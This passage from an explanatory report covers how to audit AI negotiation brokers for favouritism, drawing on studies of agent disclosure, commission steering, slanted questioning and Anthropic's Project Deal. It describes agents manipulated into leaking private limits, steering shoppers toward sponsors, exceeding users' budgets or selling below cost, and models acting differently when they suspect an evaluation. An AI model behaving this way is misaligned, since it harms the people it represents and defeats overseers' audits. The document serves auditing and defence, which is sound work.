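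A representative that bargains in such a space also has to know whether the space is really secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten models, each acting for an inventor who was answering an investor's questions. They varied what the model knew about its surroundings, and another model scored how much it revealed, from 0 to 1:

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
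|---|---|
| The space is not secure | 0.30 |
| The space is secure | 0.45 |
| The space is secure, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The space is secure, but a check fails | 0.09 |

An unproven claim of security made the models reveal about 50% more. A successful check added little on average, because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. All ten revealed less after a failed check. Bottazzi and Park used no real secure hardware and only told the models the result of the check. The newest models tested were from early 2026, so later ones may be harder to fool.

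A dishonest broker could exploit this by telling the buyer's AI representative that their conversation is secure, and then passing on the buyer's limit. The representative's developer shouldn't leave it to the model to decide whether to disclose the limit. Ordinary software can check the hardware's signed report against the published program, and withhold the limit of 120 from the model unless the two match.

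## Testing an AI broker for favouritism

To find out whether a broker treats the two sides alike, an auditor has to give it cases and compare the results, because neither rules nor secure hardware can show this. The basic tool is the paired test, which runs the same case twice and changes only one thing, such as who pays. Researchers already test other AI systems this way. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had language models review the same manuscript repeatedly and varied only the details about its authors, so the quality of the work couldn't explain a change in the verdict.

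### Running the audit

The auditor first writes cases in which it assigns both reservation prices, so it knows what they are. *Choose Your Agent* did this in a trading game, giving each player a private value for each colour of chip. The researchers could then calculate what everyone gained and the most that the group could have gained. Groups of people without AI reached 54% of that maximum. Without assigned values, an experiment can show that people like a broker but not who profits from it. The study by Yang and Nyarko has this limitation.

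Each test case for the sale needs the seller's minimum price, the buyer's maximum price, a few facts that each party will confide to the broker, and some past prices. In some cases the seller's minimum should be above the buyer's maximum, because a broker that earns a fee per deal might push through a sale that one of them ought to refuse. The wording should resemble real conversations, with no obvious sign of a test. Software can play the parties in most runs, but people should take part in some to check that the results also hold for them.

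The auditor then runs each case once with the seller paying the broker and once with the buyer paying. The change has to appear everywhere the broker would see it in real use, including its instructions and the account records. If the broker proposes 103 when the seller pays and 97 when the buyer pays, changing who pays moves the price by 6.

A broker can pass this test and still favour sellers. If the operator kept the version that earned the most while sellers were its main customers, that version might propose 110 whoever pays. To catch this, the auditor swaps the parties' roles. Suppose Anna is selling to Ben and gets 60% of the surplus. The auditor keeps their names, writing styles and order of appearance the same, but makes Ben the seller. If Ben gets the 60%, the broker favours sellers. If Anna still gets it, the broker is responding to something about Anna, and the auditor can swap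 the names and the order separately to find out what.

The order in which a language model reads two texts can have a large effect on which one it prefers. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare texts twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it preferred whichever text came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position. A broker built on Claude Haiku 4.5 might favour whichever party's interview it reads last.

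Next, the auditor removes one piece of private information at a time. If the broker proposes 112 when the buyer has told it his limit of 120, but 104 when he hasn't, it is using that information against him. The auditor can repeat the test with the seller's limit of 80 and with the buyer's Friday deadline. A change in price isn't always a fault, since a broker that openly proposes the midpoint between the limits has to use both. The auditor should therefore compare each price with the rule the parties accepted.

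For every run, the auditor records how the parties split the surplus, whether the talks failed and what the broker told each side. Failed talks should count as a gain of zero for both. Suppose the broker asks for 110 when the seller pays, and 60% of the talks succeed, but asks for 100 when the buyer pays, and all succeed. In the closed deals, the seller gets 10 more when she pays. But the broker's preference for high prices hurts both parties on average. The seller's average gain is 0.6 × 30 = 18 when she pays, compared with 20 when the buyer pays, and the buyer's average falls from 20 to 6.

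Software can check many of the broker's statements against the case file. For example, it can check a claim that the seller won't go below 117, or whether the broker gave the same list of past sales in both conversations. Judging how the parties feel is harder. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared an AI judge's ratings with those of legal experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The AI's agreement with the experts was 0.67 on the risk that a dispute would end in court, but only 0.36 on the parties' satisfaction. The experts agreed with one another no better on satisfaction (0.34), so an auditor shouldn't rely much on satisfaction ratings from either an AI or a person.

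### How many cases an audit needs

The broker's proposals will vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to who pays. If the price difference within a pair has a standard deviation of s, and the auditor wants to detect an average shift of d, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The third column of the table uses a standard deviation of 10. The last column is for someone who can only compare ordinary sales of different items and assumes those prices have a standard deviation of 20.

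| Shift in price | Share of the surplus of 40 | Pairs needed | Ordinary sales needed with each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 22 | 175 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 88 | 697 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 784 | 6,272 |

(For the smallest audits, a more exact calculation adds about two pairs.)

No single party can see a small, steady bias. If the broker adds 1 to every price, each buyer sees only one price, which could easily have been 10 higher or lower anyway. Someone who can run or collect many cases has to look for the bias, and software can run 784 pairs in a day.

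A small audit that finds no favouritism provides little reassurance. If 22 pairs show an average difference of zero, the 95% interval still runs from about −4 to 4, and a shift of 4 is a tenth of the surplus. The cases must differ, because running one case 22 times shows only how the broker handles that case. An auditor who makes 20 separate comparisons should expect about one false alarm even if the broker is impartial. The auditor should therefore name the main comparison before starting and treat the others as leads.

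### An audit of travel agents

The closest published example of such an audit concerns AI travel agents, which have a reason to recommend the hotels and airlines that pay them the most commission. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) simulated both sides with small language models. Qwen2.5-7B played the travel agent and wrote recommendations, with instructions to maximise commission. Another model played the traveller and read either the agent's message or a bare statement of the trip's price, commission rate and extras. The trip and the traveller were the same in both cases.

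The traveller model didn't decide whether to book. It gave scores for how well the trip seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, how risky the trip seemed and how urgent the decision felt. A fixed rule then added the following amount to the trip's value minus its price:

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The traveller accepted if the trip's value minus its cost, plus the effect of the message, reached a set threshold. The message could add or subtract at most 5% of the traveller's budget. Suppose a traveller with a budget of 1,000 has a threshold of 30, and the trip is worth 10 more than it costs. A bare statement that scores 0.9 for trust and 0 for everything else adds 13.5, so the total is 23.5 and the traveller refuses. A sales message that also scores 0.4 for fit adds another 12, which brings the total to 35.5, and the traveller accepts.

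Across 143 pairs, the commission message raised acceptance by 7.69 points, from 49.0% to 56.6%, with Qwen2.5-14B as the traveller. With Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance rose by 3.50 points, from 60.8% to 64.3%.

Liu used the exact McNemar test to judge whether chance could explain these differences. The test uses only the pairs in which the traveller's two decisions differed. Qwen had 13 such pairs. In 12 the traveller accepted only after the commission message, and in one only after the bare statement. If the message made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, would be 2 × (13 + 1) / 2¹³, or about 0.003.

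With Llama, the decision changed in only five pairs, all in favour of the commission message. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way with a probability of 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625, so five changed pairs cannot pass the usual 5% threshold even when they all agree. When Liu later ran 270 pairs with Llama, the decision changed in eight, again all in the same direction (p = 0.008). An auditor can use this test for any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the buyer accepts 118, but needs enough pairs in which the answer changes.

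Liu suggests that a company could report its result as 7.7 extra "commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That would be misleading, because Liu kept only borderline cases, in which a message could change the decision. The comparison also doesn't isolate the commission's effect, because an agent with no commission to earn would probably also write livelier messages than the bare statement, and some of those would win travellers over. Liu had the agent write messages under an instruction to serve the traveller, but didn't use them in this comparison. The audit of a broker avoids this second problem by comparing two proposals from the same broker with different payers.

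The commission message had its largest effect, 14.5 points, when the agent had the clearest picture of the traveller's preferences. The effect was 6.5 points with the vaguest picture and zero with the one in between. Each group had only 42 to 55 pairs, so the pattern is a reason to test whether better-informed brokers steer more, but it doesn't establish that they do.

Liu also checks the agent's messages for faults before measuring any bias, because a malfunction can hide a bias or look like one. The six checks cover format, whether each message refers to a real trip, length, refusals, repetition and leaked internal codes. Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the messages behind the main results, failed the refusal check because it refused or hedged in 55.9% of its messages, against a limit of 20%. Llama-3.1-8B, which Liu also tried as the travel agent, wrote messages with a median length of six words,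 and more than 80% contained internal codes. Telling it to write two sentences of 15 to 40 words fixed this, but Liu didn't repeat the main comparison with the repaired agent.

The simulated travellers are another weakness. Llama scored even the bare statement highly for fit (0.60 on average, compared with 0.01 for Qwen), and under some settings of the decision rule it accepted every trip. No real traveller took part, and Liu chose the rule's weights without calibrating them on real choices. Pairing the same runs more strictly also gives 409 pairs and different effect sizes. The method is a useful template, but its percentages don't estimate how much travel agents steer their customers.

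### Favouring one side by what the broker asks

*TourMart* holds the recommended trip constant, so it detects steering only in the wording of the message. A broker can also favour one side earlier, by failing to ask about things that would help the other.

Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with a simulated shopper and two products, one of them sponsored. Each product was better on one attribute, and they were equal on a third. GPT-6 Sol asked the shopper which of two attributes mattered more, and the shopper answered honestly. The same model then recommended a product from a fresh prompt that included the question and the answer but didn't mention the sponsor.

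Suppose two pairs of headphones, A and B, have the same battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is better in some other way. One shopper cares most about comfort, and another cares most about whatever A does better. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, both can truthfully answer "comfort". The assistant then picks B for both, though A would suit the second shopper much better.

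The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases when the question was neutral. The figure was the same when Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform benefited from one product but that it should remain helpful, and in 39 of those cases the model still asked about both important attributes. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The shopper did worse in 12 cases and better in none. Telling this model about a commercial interest was therefore not enough to slant its questions, but an operator could slant them with one instruction. All the cases came from a single template, and Li invented the shoppers' preferences.

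An auditor could easily miss this kind of steering. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the conversations with slanted questions, and it found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20. In five of them, the shopper lost noticeably by following the recommendation. The judge did flag all 20 on a separate check of whether the question covered the main trade-off. Auditors should therefore assess the broker's questions as well as its proposals.

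In the sale, the auditor could give each party the same number of useful facts. For example, the buyer might have found another seller who asks 95, while the seller has another buyer who offers 105. If the broker asks the seller about other offers in nearly every run, but asks the buyer in only half, the prices it proposes will tend to be too high, even when they accurately reflect what it has heard. A second, neutral question may be a simple remedy. When Li's system asked one wherever the first answer left too much doubt, the shoppers' losses almost disappeared.

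### Tests of AI representatives

There is more evidence about AI agents that bargain for one party. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a paired test with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

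Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The same items were for sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for them.

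| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These differences are sizeable, given that the average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. Across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

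The participants hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Most readers in the sponsored book experiment also failed to notice any persuasion.

The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so unfair deals in opposite directions would also average about 4. The participants were colleagues trading mostly cheap items, and only 52 of them finished the survey. The agents also chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better deals rather than bargaining harder. Even so, an operator could use the same design to test a broker. It could run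 parallel versions of a real negotiation, with the seller paying for the broker in one and the buyer paying in the other, and carry out only one of the deals.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model, so that doing well in only one role couldn't inflate a model's results. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget a sale should be impossible.

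To measure what a weaker representative costs its user, Zhu and colleagues used the 39 cases that every pairing in this comparison had completed. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got 6% off the retail price. Compared with that discounted price, sellers using a weaker model received between 7% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 14% (GPT-3.5) less, and buyers using a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more. Zhu and colleagues call the sellers' losses lost profit, but the percentages are falls in the price received, so the percentage loss of profit after the wholesale cost would be larger.

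Some agents also ignored their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. GPT-4.1's rates were 2.2% and 0.7%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. An auditor should still include a case in which the buyer's representative accepts 125 after telling the broker his limit is 120. If the broker closes the deal without checking with him, it has put the sale ahead of his interests.

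Knowing the buyer's limit also changed how agents bargained for the buyer. Agents with large budgets tended to accept any price within the budget, and got an average discount almost nine percentage points smaller than agents with small budgets did. Some revealed the budget as soon as the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A broker could learn a buyer's limit from the buyer's agent just as easily, even if the buyer had meant to keep it private.

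All these agents were representatives, so none of the results measures how impartial a mediator is. Hale and Gratch warn that a language model's biases could keep it from mediating neutrally, but they didn't test for favouritism. Liu and colleagues' evaluation framework, PROMEDIATE, scores how well a mediator moves a group towards consensus, and they describe fairness between participants as an open challenge. No published study seems to have planted a known bias in an AI mediator to see whether an audit would find it.

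Such a study would need few resources. Researchers could instruct some copies of a working broker to raise the price by 1, 3 or 6, leave other copies unchanged, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. They could then judge how much to trust a finding of no bias by measuring the share of biased copies the auditor catches and the share of honest ones it wrongly accuses. The test should also include copies selected for earning the most from sellers, since that kind of bias doesn't appear in any instruction.

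### What weakens an audit

An outside auditor usually can't change who pays the broker or read its instructions, and Liu notes that outsiders can't check the rules companies write into their own prompts. Records of real sales aren't enough to detect favouritism, because the auditor doesn't know what the parties would have accepted. Li makes a similar point about shoppers' true preferences. The auditor can instead pose as both the buyer and the seller, with invented limits on what each would accept. It can then test the effects of roles, names and confidences, but it can test the effect of payment only if the operator lets either side pay. A full audit therefore needs the operator's cooperation or a law that requires it.

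A result also applies only to the version the auditor tested. The operator can change the instructions the next day, and the company behind the model can update it without telling the operator. Liu warns that a rule in a prompt can stop working after such a change without anyone noticing. The auditor should alternate between the two payers throughout the test, so that an update halfway through doesn't look like bias. The operator should rerun the cases after every change, and some should stay secret so that nobody can tune the broker to pass them.

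Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening.

The hardest problem is that people disagree about what division is fair. The payment test avoids this problem by comparing the broker only with itself, since an impartial mediator's proposals shouldn't depend on who pays. But if the broker proposes 110 regardless of who pays or who sells, the seller always gets 75% of the surplus. That share is too large if the parties should split the surplus equally, but reasonable if similar items sell for 110. The auditor can't choose between these standards for the parties,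 but it can ask the operator to state the broker's rule before the test, then measure how far the proposals depart from that rule and in whose favour.
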